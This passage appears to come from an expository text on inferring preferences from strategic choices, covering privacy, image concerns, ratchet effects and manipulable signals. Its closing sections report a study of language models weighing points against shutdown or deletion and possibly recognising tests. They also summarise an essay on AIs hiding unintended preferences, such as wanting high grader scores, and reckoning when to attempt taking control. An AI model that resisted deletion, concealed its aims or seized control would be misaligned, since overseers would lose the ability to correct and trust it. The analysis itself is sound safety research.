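Monotonicity has no effect because Alice never chooses between an option that reveals less and one that reveals more. On a menu of three options, for example, choosing any of them reveals exactly two comparisons. Her choices from different menus can't contradict each other either, because (a, {a over b}) and (a, {a over b, a over c}) are different pairs. This is similar to redescribing an apple as "an apple when there are two apples".

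### Why any ranking fits

The observer usually wants to know how Alice ranks the options themselves. Monotone preferences may not contain such a ranking, since she might prefer a to b when paired with some inferences but not others. Cummings and colleagues therefore add *separability*, which means that if she prefers (x, B) to (y, B) for one B, she does so for every B. This gives Alice an underlying ranking of the options, which she would follow if her choice did not affect what the observer learned.

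Even so, the observer can't learn the agent's underlying ranking from its choices. For any record of choices and any ranking of the options, some monotone and separable privacy preference has that underlying ranking and produces those choices. With three options there are 24 choice functions and six rankings, and all 144 combinations are possible. The result holds for every collection of menus, so choosing the menus carefully doesn't help.

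To see why, suppose that Alice takes b from {a,b}. Then she ranks

(b, {b over a}) above (a, {a over b}).

If she really likes a better than b, separability requires her to rank

(a, {b over a}) above (b, {b over a}).

These don't conflict. The second comparison involves a case that no choice from the menu can produce, in which Alice gets a but the observer concludes that she prefers b. Separability only compares pairs that reveal the same thing, and choosing different options from a menu always reveals different things.

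The full proof shows that the required comparisons never form a cycle, since any set of comparisons without a cycle extends to a complete ranking. Draw an arrow from each pair to every pair that it has to beat:

- *Monotone arrows* lead to the same option with more revealed.
- *Ranking arrows* lead to an option lower in the underlying ranking, with the same things revealed.
- *Choice arrows* lead from the pair that Alice took to a pair that she rejected on the same menu.

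Monotone arrows increase the number of comparisons revealed, and the other arrows leave that number unchanged, so a path that follows a monotone arrow can't return to its start. Suppose a path with no monotone arrows follows a choice arrow to a rejected pair, such as (a, {a over b}). No choice arrow leaves this pair, because only the menu {a,b} could produce it, and Alice chose b from that menu. A ranking arrow leads to a pair in which she gets something other than a while the observer still infers "a over b". No menu produces that pair, so no choice arrow leaves it. From then on, the path can only move down the underlying ranking, so it can't return to its start.

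The theorem puts no limit on how much Alice may care about an inference, so her concern for privacy can be set to fit the data, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner could connect any behaviour to any goal. An observer could learn more by having good evidence that she cares only a little, or by letting her choose in secret. If nobody will learn what she takes from {a,b}, she compares (a, nothing) with (b, nothing), and by separability her choice shows which she likes better.

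### Observers who know that the agent is hiding something

Although Alice thinks the observer is naive, the theorem shows that even an observer who knows all about her concern for privacy can't tell which ranking she has.

Alice might also assume that the observer is more perceptive. Her camera choices violate the weak axiom, which could reveal that she is hiding something, and she may want to keep that private too. Cummings and colleagues divide this kind of reasoning into levels. A level-0 agent ignores the observer. A level-1 agent, like Alice so far, believes the observer thinks it is level 0, and a level-2 agent believes the observer thinks it is level 1. When a level-2 agent chooses b from {a,b}, it expects the observer to conclude that it ranks (b, {b over a}) above (a, {a over b}), and it cares about revealing that.

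The theorem holds at level 1 and above. The proof is almost the same, because choosing any option on a menu still reveals the same number of comparisons, and no two options reveal the same ones. Cummings and colleagues see no reason for Alice to go beyond level 2. A violation of the weak axiom can prove that she isn't at level 0, but no behaviour can rule out level 1.

### Putting a number on each inference

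To learn anything from these choices, the observer has to restrict how Alice weighs options against inferences. Cummings and colleagues propose an *additive* model. Option x gives Alice utility u(x), but for every option y that she passes over, she pays a penalty v(x,y) for revealing that she ranks x above y. She takes the option with the highest

u(x) − (the sum of v(x,y) over every other option y on the menu).

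Suppose an agent gets utilities of 5, 4 and 1 from a, b and c. Revealing that it prefers a to b reduces its utility by 2, and revealing that it prefers b to c also reduces it by 2. The other inferences have no effect on its utility.

| Menu | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a,b} | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | – | b |
| {a,b,c} | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 | a |

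Alice likes a best, but she chooses b when the menu has only a and b, because choosing a would embarrass her. Adding c, which she doesn't want, makes choosing b embarrassing too, so she chooses a. An observer who assumes the additive model can infer that she minds revealing a preference for b over c more than she minds revealing a preference for a over c. In general, if adding y to the menu changes an agent's choice from z to x, then v(z,y) must be greater than v(x,y), where v(x,y) is how much the agent minds revealing a preference for x over y. The observer can't confirm from these choices that privacy is the reason, because an agent who prefers a but overlooked it on the shorter menu would make the same choices.

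Unlike the earlier assumptions, additivity rules out some behaviour. Suppose an agent takes a from {a,b}, b from {b,c} and c from {a,c}, and adding d to each menu changes its choice:

- from a to b, so v(a,d) > v(b,d);
- from b to c, so v(b,d) > v(c,d);
- from c to a, so v(c,d) > v(a,d).

No numbers satisfy all three conditions.

Looking for cycles like this one is quick but doesn't catch every violation. For a complete test, the observer writes down an inequality for each rejected option on each menu. Alice's choice of a from {a,b,c} gives two:

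u(a) − v(a,b) − v(a,c) > u(b) − v(b,a) − v(b,c)

u(a) − v(a,b) − v(a,c) > u(c) − v(c,a) − v(c,b)

The inequalities only add and subtract the unknown numbers, so the observer can use linear programming to check whether any utilities and penalties satisfy them all. With n options there are n² unknowns, but the number of inequalities grows much faster. An observer who has seen a choice from every menu needs 4,097 inequalities for ten options and more than nine million for twenty, although most real records of choices would be far shorter.

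Passing this test doesn't reveal Alice's ranking. Whenever a menu contains b, she either takes b or reveals that she prefers something else to it. Adding 2 to her utility from b therefore affects her choices in the same way as adding 2 to each penalty for passing over b. The observer could raise u(b) from 4 to 6, lower both of those penalties by 2, and predict the same choices, although b would now rank first. One of the penalties falls below zero, which the model forbids, but adding 2 to every penalty fixes this without changing any choice, because all the options on a menu reveal the same number of comparisons. In this way, any record that fits the additive model fits it with every possible ranking.

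Cummings and colleagues suggest estimating the model from data with standard methods. To infer a ranking from it, the observer also has to know something about the size of the penalties, and money can help with that. If no inference is worth more than $5 to Alice, and she chooses b over a plus $10, then she prefers b to a.

*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) gives some idea of what privacy is worth to people, apart from any losses from how a company later uses the information (the subject of the next section). People wanted between $0.14 and $2.37 on average to share one piece of personal information with a company, depending on what it was. The 5% who valued privacy most wanted at least $2.19 to $5.08, so a limit that suits most people could be badly wrong for a few.

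The value people appear to place on privacy may also depend on how the observer measures it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and a trackable one worth $12. People tended to keep whichever card they started with. An observer would conclude that anonymity is worth more than $2 to those who started with the anonymous card and less than $2 to those who started with the trackable one.

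### Hiding in the middle

When Alice takes b from {a,b}, she hides that she prefers a by letting the observer believe she prefers b. In *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) study an agent that wants the observer to stay unsure rather than to hold any particular belief.

Their example is a politician voting on three tourism plans for a scenic region. One scores 3 for the economy and 0 for nature, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 1.5 for each. The politician gives each goal a weight of 0, 1 or 2. Onlookers initially consider all nine combinations equally likely, so their uncertainty is 3.17 bits. They expect the politician to vote by the logit rule, and they update their beliefs with Bayes's rule. A vote for either extreme plan removes about 0.6 bits of uncertainty, while a vote for the compromise removes only about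 0.2.

A politician who wants to be hard to read should therefore vote for the compromise. The politician loses nothing by doing so if the two goals have equal weights. With a weight of 2 on the economy and 1 on nature, the compromise is worth 4.5 and the pro-economy plan 6, so the politician loses 1.5 by hiding. Onlookers who realise that the politician may be hiding should learn even less from a vote for the compromise, because it could come from someone with strong views.

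Chorus and colleagues tested whether people can hide the rule behind their choices when they have a reason to. In each round, one student chose from five options, following a secret rule that permitted three of them. Another student saw the choice and could guess the rule. The chooser earned €10 only if the onlooker didn't guess, so misleading the onlooker into a wrong guess earned the chooser nothing. The onlooker earned €5 for not guessing, €10 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

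Choosers picked the least revealing option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the most revealing one 9% of the time. Onlookers guessed in 17% of rounds. The 62 players were studying the statistics of choice and had money at stake, so the game is evidence that people can hide their reasons, but it doesn't show how often they want to.

### Looking generous

Other agents are happy for an observer to learn about them, as long as what it learns is flattering. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) examines how this concern for image affects two ways of measuring what a good cause is worth to someone. The two methods are a single take-it-or-leave-it choice between money and a donation, and a price list, where a random draw decides which choice counts.

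In their model there are two types of people. To put numbers on it, suppose that a donation is worth €120 to high types and €40 to low types, and that each type makes up half of the population. People know their own type, but the audience sees only their choices. Unlike the observer Alice imagines, this audience understands that people want to look good. Someone who gives up c euros for the donation gets

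(the donation's value to them − c) + I × (the probability the audience gives to their being a high type).

Someone who takes the money instead keeps c and gets only the last term, with the probability the audience then assigns. I is the value in euros of convincing the audience that one is certainly a high type rather than a low type. The audience may also be the same person later, since people who no longer remember exactly how they felt may judge their character by what they did.

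The table shows how much each type would always give up for the donation when the prices on the list are spread evenly from €0 to €200.

| Value of image, I | Low type, single offer | Low type, list | High type, single offer | High type, list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €0 | €40 | €40 | €120 | €120 |
| €10 | €45 | €40 | €125 | €120 |
| €36 | €58 | €40 | €138 | €160 |
| €140 | €110 | €200 | €190 | €200 |

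Both methods give the true values without image concerns, but only the list does when I is €10. Suppose the single offer is €44. If everyone donates at that price, the audience still gives each donor a 50% chance of being a high type, which is worth €5 to the donor. The audience would assume that anyone who refused was a low type. A low type who donates therefore gives up €44 for a donation worth €40 to them and €5 in image, and comes out €1 ahead.

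To pass for a high type on the list, a low type must choose the donation at every price up to €120. The randomly drawn price falls between €40 and €120 with a probability of 0.4, and the low type then loses €40 on average, so the expected loss is €16. The low type answers honestly because this loss is greater than the value of the image. Bénabou and colleagues call this the *discouragement effect*.

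Two other effects make it cheaper to look good on the list. If the amount drawn is above the highest price at which someone chose the donation, their generous answers cost them nothing (the *cheap-talk effect*). If it is lower, they give up only the amount drawn (the *cheap-act effect*). A low type would lose €80 by donating in response to a single offer of €120, but only €16 on average by choosing the donation up to €120 on the list. When image matters more, people choose the donation up to higher prices. The cheap-talk effect then weakens because fewer draws are above their limit, while the cheap-act effect grows because the average amount they would pay falls further below that limit.

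When I is €36, high types have to choose the donation at prices up to €160 to stop low types from imitating them. Once I is above €128, both types choose the donation at every price. They appear to think that no sum could justify giving it up, although half of them value it at only €40. The average price on the list is €100, so choosing the donation at every price costs much less than turning down €200 for certain. An observer who wants the true values should therefore use a list when image matters little and a single offer when it matters a lot.

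These figures depend on how the audience interprets unexpected choices. Models like this one often allow several outcomes in which everyone's behaviour and beliefs are consistent, and Bénabou and colleagues use standard rules to choose between them. *Moral Inversion* (2026) considers a related problem with public endorsements. If everyone knows that people gain by endorsing a view, that gain changes what later observers can learn from an endorsement, even when people's private information stays the same.

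### A donation that saves a life

Bénabou and colleagues tested the model with 697 participants in Bonn. Participants could take money for themselves or have the experimenters give €350 to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, enough to treat five patients and, on average, save one life. Some participants faced a single offer of €100, and others a list of prices from €0 to €200 in steps of €10.

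In the low-visibility version, a randomly chosen participant handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so not even the experimenters could link a choice to a person. In the high-visibility version, participants knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how generous it was. The table shows how many chose the donation over €100.

| | Single offer | Price list |
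| --- | --- | --- |
| Low visibility | 59% | 48% |
| High visibility | 63% | 72% |

The results reverse as predicted, but neither comparison between the methods is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065 for low visibility and 0.070 for high). The evidence that visibility matters more on a list is stronger. Visibility raised donations by 24 percentage points with the list and by 4 with the single offer, and the difference is significant at the 1% level.

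The reversal is also hard to derive from the two-type model at exactly this price. Choosing the donation everywhere on the list costs €100 on average, the same as accepting the single offer, so the list doesn't make it cheaper to look incorruptible. With only two types, the list can't switch from producing fewer donations than a €100 offer to producing more. Bénabou and colleagues expect such borderline cases to disappear when people's values vary more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

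A control experiment with 366 other people tested whether the two methods give different results even when image isn't at stake. It replaced the donation with a €35 voucher for the university's online shop and made all sums of money a tenth as large. With the single offer, 25% of people chose the voucher over €10, compared with 30% with the list, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.35). This makes it less likely that the list itself puts people off. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that lists raise such choices by nine percentage points, about as much as in the high-visibility version. But an effect that always worked in one direction couldn't produce a reversal.

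Visibility also raised the share of people who seemed to value saving a life above any sum of money. In the low-visibility version, 26% chose the donation even over €200, compared with 44% in the high-visibility version. The share who would refuse any sum is probably below 26%, since some of those people might have accepted more than €200.

### What anonymity can and can't remove

Sealed envelopes and similar precautions can stop people who trust them from choosing to impress others. The precautions would also remove Alice's reason to hide. But anonymity doesn't stop people from judging themselves.

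*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews many experiments in which people forgo money to protect their view of themselves. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government. Between a quarter and a third refused. In another experiment, 40% of a group of German students wouldn't click anonymously on "I support the destruction of the environment", although they understood that the only effect would be a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer.

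Doubts about anonymity don't seem to explain why the Pakistani men refused, because fewer refused when Bursztyn and colleagues made the answers public. Bénabou and Henkel attribute the refusals to self-image. But a plain dislike of thanking the US government would lead to the same refusals, and making choices more private can't distinguish the two explanations.

An observer can test for self-image more directly by changing how much people think about themselves. Armin Falk offered people money to give someone else a painful but harmless electric shock. Some saw themselves in a mirror or live video next to their screens, while others saw a neutral video or nothing. Those who could see themselves were significantly less likely to take the money, although the options and consequences were the same. The dictators who chose not to learn how their decision affected the other person may also have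 been protecting their self-image.

People can still compare themselves with others when their own choices are private. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) varies how visible people's decal purchases are, to separate the wish to keep up with others from the wish to impress them. Participants spent considerably more in later rounds, when they could revise their purchases after seeing what others had bought. An observer who wants to limit such comparisons must also hide other people's choices from the agent.

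Looking good, even to oneself, costs more when choices have real consequences. In an experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter, people offered significantly more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when they had to pay. There was no significant gap for a restaurant voucher, which does little for anyone's self-image. The Bonn experiment falls between hypothetical and real choice, because only about one participant in ten had their choices carried out. In the model, this has the same effect as making image ten times as important, so even the 48% who chose the donation on the anonymous price list may overstate how many would give up €100 if every choice were carried out.

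## Agents who expect the observer to act on what it learns

Alice hid her taste in cameras because she disliked being known. Other agents care only about how the observer will act on what it learns. If a shopper pays $8 without hesitating, the shop may charge $10 next time. People who lie in a paid experiment to get better questions have a similar motive, but the experiment soon ends. Here the observer keeps dealing with the agent and can use what it has learned to take more from the agent.

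### A sale in two months

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*, after the tool that turns in only one direction. In centrally planned economies, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher target the next year, so its managers had a reason to hold back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled the effect in 1985, and Oliver Hart and Tirole studied the case of an owner who repeatedly rents something to the same customer in 1988.

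In a simple example, a seller offers a one-month subscription in each of two months. Half of the buyers value each month at $10 and the other half at $6. Each buyer knows their own value, but the seller knows only the proportions. Supplying the subscription costs nothing, and the seller can't make a binding promise about the second month's price.

In the second month buyers have no later month to consider, so they pay any price up to their value. If the seller knows that a buyer's value is high, it charges $10, which leaves the buyer with no gain. If it knows that the value is low, it charges $6. It also charges $6 if it has learned nothing, because selling to everyone at $6 earns more than selling to half of them at $10.

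Now suppose the seller asks $8 in the first month. Low-value buyers refuse, so anyone who accepts must have the high value. A high-value buyer compares these outcomes:

| | Gain in month 1 | Gain in month 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys at $8 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Refuses | $0 | $4 | $4 |

The same comparison applies to any first price p above $6. A high-value buyer gains 10 − p dollars by buying, which is less than $4, and gains $4 by refusing. High-value buyers therefore refuse, just as low-value buyers do. Economists call it *pooling* when agents of different types make the same choice. Prices of $6 or less don't separate the types either, because everyone buys. An observer who took the first month's refusals at face value would conclude that nobody thinks the subscription is worth $8, when half of the buyers do.

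If more than 60% of buyers had the high value, a seller who had learned nothing would charge $10 in the second month, and some high-value buyers would then accept a first price above $6. They couldn't all accept it, because a refusal would then prove that the buyer had the low value, and each high-value buyer would do better to refuse and pay $6 later.

### Patience and promises

Impatient buyers' values are easier to infer from their choices. Suppose buyers multiply next month's gains by a discount factor δ. A high-value buyer then accepts a first price p if 10 − p is at least 4δ, so the highest price that separates the types is 10 − 4δ. With δ = ½, this is $8.

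But separating the types can reduce the seller's revenue. If the seller discounts the future at the same rate as the buyers, it earns on average ½(10 − 4δ) per buyer in the first month. In the second month it charges each buyer their full value, which averages $8. The discounted total is 5 + 6δ. Charging everyone $6 in both months earns 6 + 6δ, so separating the types costs the seller $1 per buyer, however patient everyone is. A seller who wants only revenue would therefore not do it, though a researcher might accept the loss to get the information.

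The result changes if only the buyers are impatient. A seller that counts both months equally earns 13 − 2δ by separating the types and 12 by always charging $6, so learning earns more when δ is below ½. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that many positive results about learning prices from strategic buyers assume that buyers discount the future more than sellers do.

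A seller who can make binding promises may not need to learn anything. Suppose 80% of buyers have the high value and nobody discounts the future. A seller who commits to charging $10 in both months earns an average of $16 per buyer. Without commitment, the seller can earn at most $14, by selling to everyone at $6 and then charging $10. It can't earn $16 because high-value buyers who expect a lower price after refusing won't all pay $10 in the first month.

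Nancy Stokey showed in 1979 that when buyers' values never change, even a seller with full power to commit can't do better than a constant price. When values change over time, Banchio and Yang (2021) explain in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, such a seller would like to promise a lower second price to people who bought than to people who refused, much as a loyalty scheme does. Without commitment, this promise isn't credible, because someone who bought in the first period probably still has a high value, and the seller will want to charge them more in the second.

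Banchio and Yang prove that a seller who can't commit therefore earns no more than it would by posting both prices in advance, even though it may learn something about its buyers along the way. The result covers sellers who only set prices, and it assumes that a high value now makes a high value later more likely. If a purchase made the buyer less keen on the next one, the seller would want to follow it with a lower price, and buyers would have no reason to hide a high value.

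### Stuffing envelopes

The ratchet effect is hard to detect in real workplaces because nobody knows how much workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, solved this by first measuring how much people produced when they had no reason to hold back. Participants at Texas Tech University stuffed and sealed fundraising letters in two ten-minute periods. A baseline group earned 20 cents per letter throughout. In another group, anyone who finished more than 29 letters in the first period earned only 10 cents per letter in the second.

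People in the baseline group finished an average of about 35 letters in the first period and, with some practice, 45 in the second. Under the threat of a pay cut, someone that fast would earn about $11.40 in total by working at full speed in both periods, and about $14.70 by stopping at 29 letters in the first period and working at full speed in the second. Even someone as fast as the quickest people in the baseline group would have earned $1.30 more by stopping at 29.

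Two further groups faced a collective version of the rule, in which the rate fell for all seven people in a session if at least four of them finished more than 29 letters. In one of these groups, the seven could first talk in private for three minutes.

| | People | Average letters, first period | Finished 29 or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat of a pay cut | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| Judged individually | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
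| Judged as a group | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Judged as a group, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Of the 45 people judged individually, 16 stopped at 28 or 29 letters, compared with one of the 42 in the baseline. An employer who took the output at face value would have underestimated this group's ability by about 15%. People who held back also got less practice, which made them less productive in the second period, so their output understated what they could have done even when they had no reason to hide it.

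The experiment shows that people hold back when told exactly what they will lose by producing a lot, but not that they would foresee the loss themselves or that an employer would impose it. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval had participants play the firms as well as the workers and still found substantial ratchet effects. But in a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most agents revealed their productivity in the first period, and the participants in charge seldom raised the quota afterwards. The effect seems to require an observer who exploits what it learns and an agent who expects this.

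### Watching less closely

Judging people as a group almost removed the effect. Someone who holds back is certain to lose pay, but everyone shares the benefit of keeping the higher rate, so each person would rather leave the holding back to others. However, an employer who judges the group can no longer act on what any one person can do. Three minutes of conversation also brought much of the effect back, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the effect under individual judging. The share of people who stopped at 29 or fewer clearly rose, but the fall in average output was only marginally significant.

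An observer can also watch less closely by using a noisier measure. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies an investor who receives noisy performance reports from a startup and decides whether to keep funding it. A startup that isn't viable can pay to boost its figures so that they grow like those of a viable one.

The investor does best with some noise in the reports. If the reports are nothing but noise, the investor learns nothing. If there is almost no noise, an unviable startup that didn't boost its figures would be exposed almost at once. So if the investor can withdraw quickly, the startup boosts its figures nearly all the time, and the investor, who expects this, again learns almost nothing useful.

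A startup boosts its results most when the investor is about to withdraw, because a good report matters most then. Expected performance can therefore rise just before funding stops. Strong figures from a startup under suspicion deserve less weight than the same figures from a trusted one.

Slower decisions can also help. If the investor can seldom withdraw, a startup gains less from faking its figures, and more precise reports become useful again. The drawback is that the investor keeps funding bad startups for longer. None of this helps if the agent is patient enough. As the investor and the startup care more about the future, the useful information in the reports shrinks to zero.

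### Committing to underuse what the choices reveal

Posting all prices in advance is an extreme commitment, because the seller ignores everything it learns. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) that an observer can often do better by using the information but giving it less weight than seems warranted.

Suppose a firm wants to match each worker's target to their true capacity, which it has to infer from their output. For each extra unit of output it raises the target by β. The higher β is, the more workers gain by holding back, and some are better at it than others. Say that each worker holds back by β times their skill at hiding, that skill and capacity are unrelated, and that both have a variance of 1. The firm knows how much workers hold back on average and corrects for it. Its average squared error is then

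(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term comes from real differences in capacity that the firm ignores, and the second comes from differences in how much agents hide, which the firm mistakes for differences in capacity.

| Weight on output, β | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 |

Taking output entirely at face value is as bad as ignoring it. A firm that can't commit to a weight ends up at 0.68, the only weight that is still best after workers have responded to it. Committing to 0.59 reduces the error because workers hide less. But once workers have produced this more honest output, the firm could reduce the error further, to 0.26, by raising the weight to 0.74. To keep its commitment, the firm must forgo that improvement. If workers suspect that it will raise the weight, they will hide more from the start.

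### When other agents are watching

An observer who can't bind itself may still keep its word if it would lose enough by breaking it. It has little to lose with a single agent, because an agent that has revealed its type has nothing left to withhold, but it has more to lose when it deals with many agents. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) models a manager who employs many workers, some of whom can produce at a lower cost than others. The manager promises good terms to efficient workers who identify themselves. If the manager breaks this promise to any of them, all the workers find out and nobody reveals anything again.

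The promise holds only while the manager has something left to learn, so the efficient workers have to reveal themselves a few at a time. Each then goes through two phases. In the first, the worker produces more than the amount that maximises the joint gain and is paid enough to cover an *inefficient* worker's costs. The excess of that payment over the worker's real costs is the reward for honesty, and it shrinks over time. In the second phase, the manager pays only the worker's real costs, so the worker gains nothing more.

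A single large payment at the start would leave the manager fewer promises to break. But an inefficient worker could then pretend to be efficient, take the money and quit.

This remedy has two main drawbacks. The manager pays rewards to everyone who comes forward, and newly revealed workers produce too much while unrevealed ones produce too little. When everyone is patient, all the efficient workers eventually reveal themselves if the value of what the manager still expects to learn outweighs these drawbacks, and none do otherwise.

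The arrangement also depends on workers hearing how the manager has treated others. Talking helped people hide what they could do in Cardella and Depew's experiment, but here it helps them be honest because they can tell each other if the manager breaks a promise.

Competition between employers can also protect honest workers. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, it nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. A worker whose ability is known can leave a firm that exploits that knowledge, but the option to leave also limits how much the firm can profit from what it learns.

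### When learning about an opponent pays

Selling repeatedly to the same buyer is a special case of a repeated *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds. For example, a security agency might announce how often it will patrol each site, and an attacker then picks a target. The agency doesn't know which targets the attacker values, but it could try to learn this from past attacks.

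In the pricing game, a seller facing a patient, strategic buyer whose value never changes can't gain by learning. Albert and colleagues study whether this is typical of games in which a leader, like the seller, can commit to how it will respond to the past choices of a follower, like the buyer. The follower has one of several fixed types, and both sides discount the future equally. They prove that if the payoffs are random and generated in a way that meets a certain condition, the chance that the leader can gain from learning approaches 100% as the number of possible types grows.

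Pricing is unusual because every buyer wants the same thing, a low price, and one buyer can get it by imitating another. Imitation doesn't help the customers of a canteen that can serve each of them either fish or curry each day, if half eat only fish and half eat only curry. Suppose the canteen serves everyone fish on the first day, then switches those who refused it to curry. From the second day, everyone gets what they like, and a curry eater who pretended to like fish would only get more fish. Over two days, the canteen sells an average of 1.5 meals per customer, compared with 1 if it never learns their preferences.

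So an observer should ask whether an agent would do better by successfully imitating another type than by revealing its own. If not, the agent has no reason to hide its type. Albert and colleagues also show that the leader's best policy of learning from followers' choices does at least as well as a fixed policy that lets followers state their type directly.

But real opponents don't have random payoffs. An attacker loses when the agency learns which targets it values, so security may have more in common with pricing than with the canteen. The result also depends on the leader's aim. Santiago Balseiro and colleagues had earlier found conditions under which a fixed policy is best for a leader who wants the best worst-case outcome. Albert and colleagues' games satisfy these conditions, but their leader wants to do well on average.

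Finding the best learning policy is computationally hard in general. In simulations, a simpler policy that learns for a set number of rounds and then exploits what it has learned came close to the best one.

### Comparing with a final round

An observer can also look for strategic behaviour directly by offering the same menu when the choice can't affect later offers. In the two-month sale, a high-value buyer refuses $8 in the first month but would accept it in the second, while a low-value buyer would refuse it in both. If a choice changes only because it can no longer affect later offers, the earlier choice was partly strategic.

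An agent's late choices may differ from its early ones because it has gained practice or grown bored, so it is better to tell a random half of the agents that the round is the last and compare the two halves. The round also has to be final in every respect that matters to the agent. A worker on the last day of a job, for example, may still want a good reference.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) applied this comparison to language models. Each prompt described a game in which the model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five of the six scenarios, picking 3 also had an unpleasant consequence, such as losing capabilities, being shut down, or possibly being deleted. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The strength of the consequence varied from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

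Most combinations of model and scenario showed little preference to explain. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models in six scenarios and found a clear trade-off, either gradual or at a threshold, in only 5 of the 48 combinations, and no trade-off in 26.

They then repeated the test with six of the models, this time collecting 10 answers per level and adding a sentence to say that this was the final round. A model that had avoided 3 only to protect its ability to score later should now pick 3 more often. The table shows the estimated level at which a model would pick 3 half the time, so a higher number means the model keeps picking 3 at worse levels. A number above 10 means the model mostly picked 3 even at the worst level.

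| Model | Loss of capabilities: ordinary, then final | Deletion: ordinary, then final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 16.0, then 20.1 | 4.1, then 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3, then 9.0 | 3.9, then 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2, then 6.6 | 1.1, then 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6, then 2.9 | 4.5, then 3.5 |

Three of these four models tolerated a greater loss of capabilities in the final round, as the strategic explanation predicts. Only GPT-5 tolerated a greater risk of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less tolerant of both. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that a purely strategic explanation doesn't fit the results, and that only GPT-5's results support it even partially.

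Their main evidence on GPT-5 is that the severity of the capability loss no longer had a significant effect on its choices in the final round (the p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.15). But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16. The final round had a fifth as many answers, so even an unchanged effect would have narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The change in GPT-5's response to deletion is larger and may be better evidence.

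A more basic objection is that the models may not have believed the round was final. Each prompt was a separate conversation with no earlier rounds, and the researchers couldn't carry out the consequences they described. A model might have recognised a test and given the answer it thought its developers wanted, whichever version it saw. The ordinary prompts didn't mention future rounds, so some models may have treated both versions as a one-round game. An observer could improve the comparison by playing several real rounds in each conversation and announcing the last round in only half of the conversations.

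The final round removes the value of future points, but deletion would last after the game ended. Even a model that believed it was in the final round would therefore have had a reason to avoid deletion if it cared about anything beyond the game. If a model still avoids deletion when told the round is final, the cause could be a direct aversion, a trained habit or a strategy that looks beyond the game.

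### Making it pay to reveal a preference

All these problems arise because an agent loses by revealing what it wants. An observer could instead try to make the agent benefit from revealing it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes this for AI systems that have acquired preferences their developers didn't intend. An AI might, for example, want a high score from the program that grades its work, whether or not the work is good. Developers could give it that score using almost no resources. An AI that wants to keep its preference has a reason to hide it if developers train the preference away whenever they find it, but has a reason to reveal it if they promise to satisfy it and the AI believes them.

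To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between

- a guaranteed benefit, such as a certain score, and
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise.

They would adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI was roughly indifferent, as an experimenter does to find the certainty equivalent of a gamble. They would then provide that benefit on every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. An AI whose preferences were all easy to satisfy would gain little by disobeying and could lose a lot.

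The AI's decision depends on how much it trusts the developers. By Redwood Research's reasoning, such an AI would try to take control only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 99% of the chance that the developers would keep their promise. If it were certain they would, it would need to be more than 99% confident of success. If it thought there was a 60% chance they would, about 59% confidence would be enough. Developers therefore have to keep their promises even during the experiments.

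Some preferences, such as an AI's wish to be stored permanently, can't honestly be granted in one trial and withheld in the next, so developers have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI says about itself. An informal trial with Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how little an offer may reveal. The model reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one conversation and refused to choose in another. It denied having hidden preferences of this kind in both, but an AI that had them and expected disapproval would say the same as one with nothing to disclose.

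The most serious objection is that an AI might also have more ambitious aims, such as gaining long-term power. It could accept the offer without revealing those aims, so acceptance doesn't distinguish it from a harmless AI. Meeting its easily satisfied preferences might even make it more dangerous. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part would largely determine what the AI does, although the AI would still have a reason to avoid getting caught. Before making the offer, developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, and they can't get that evidence from its answer to the offer.
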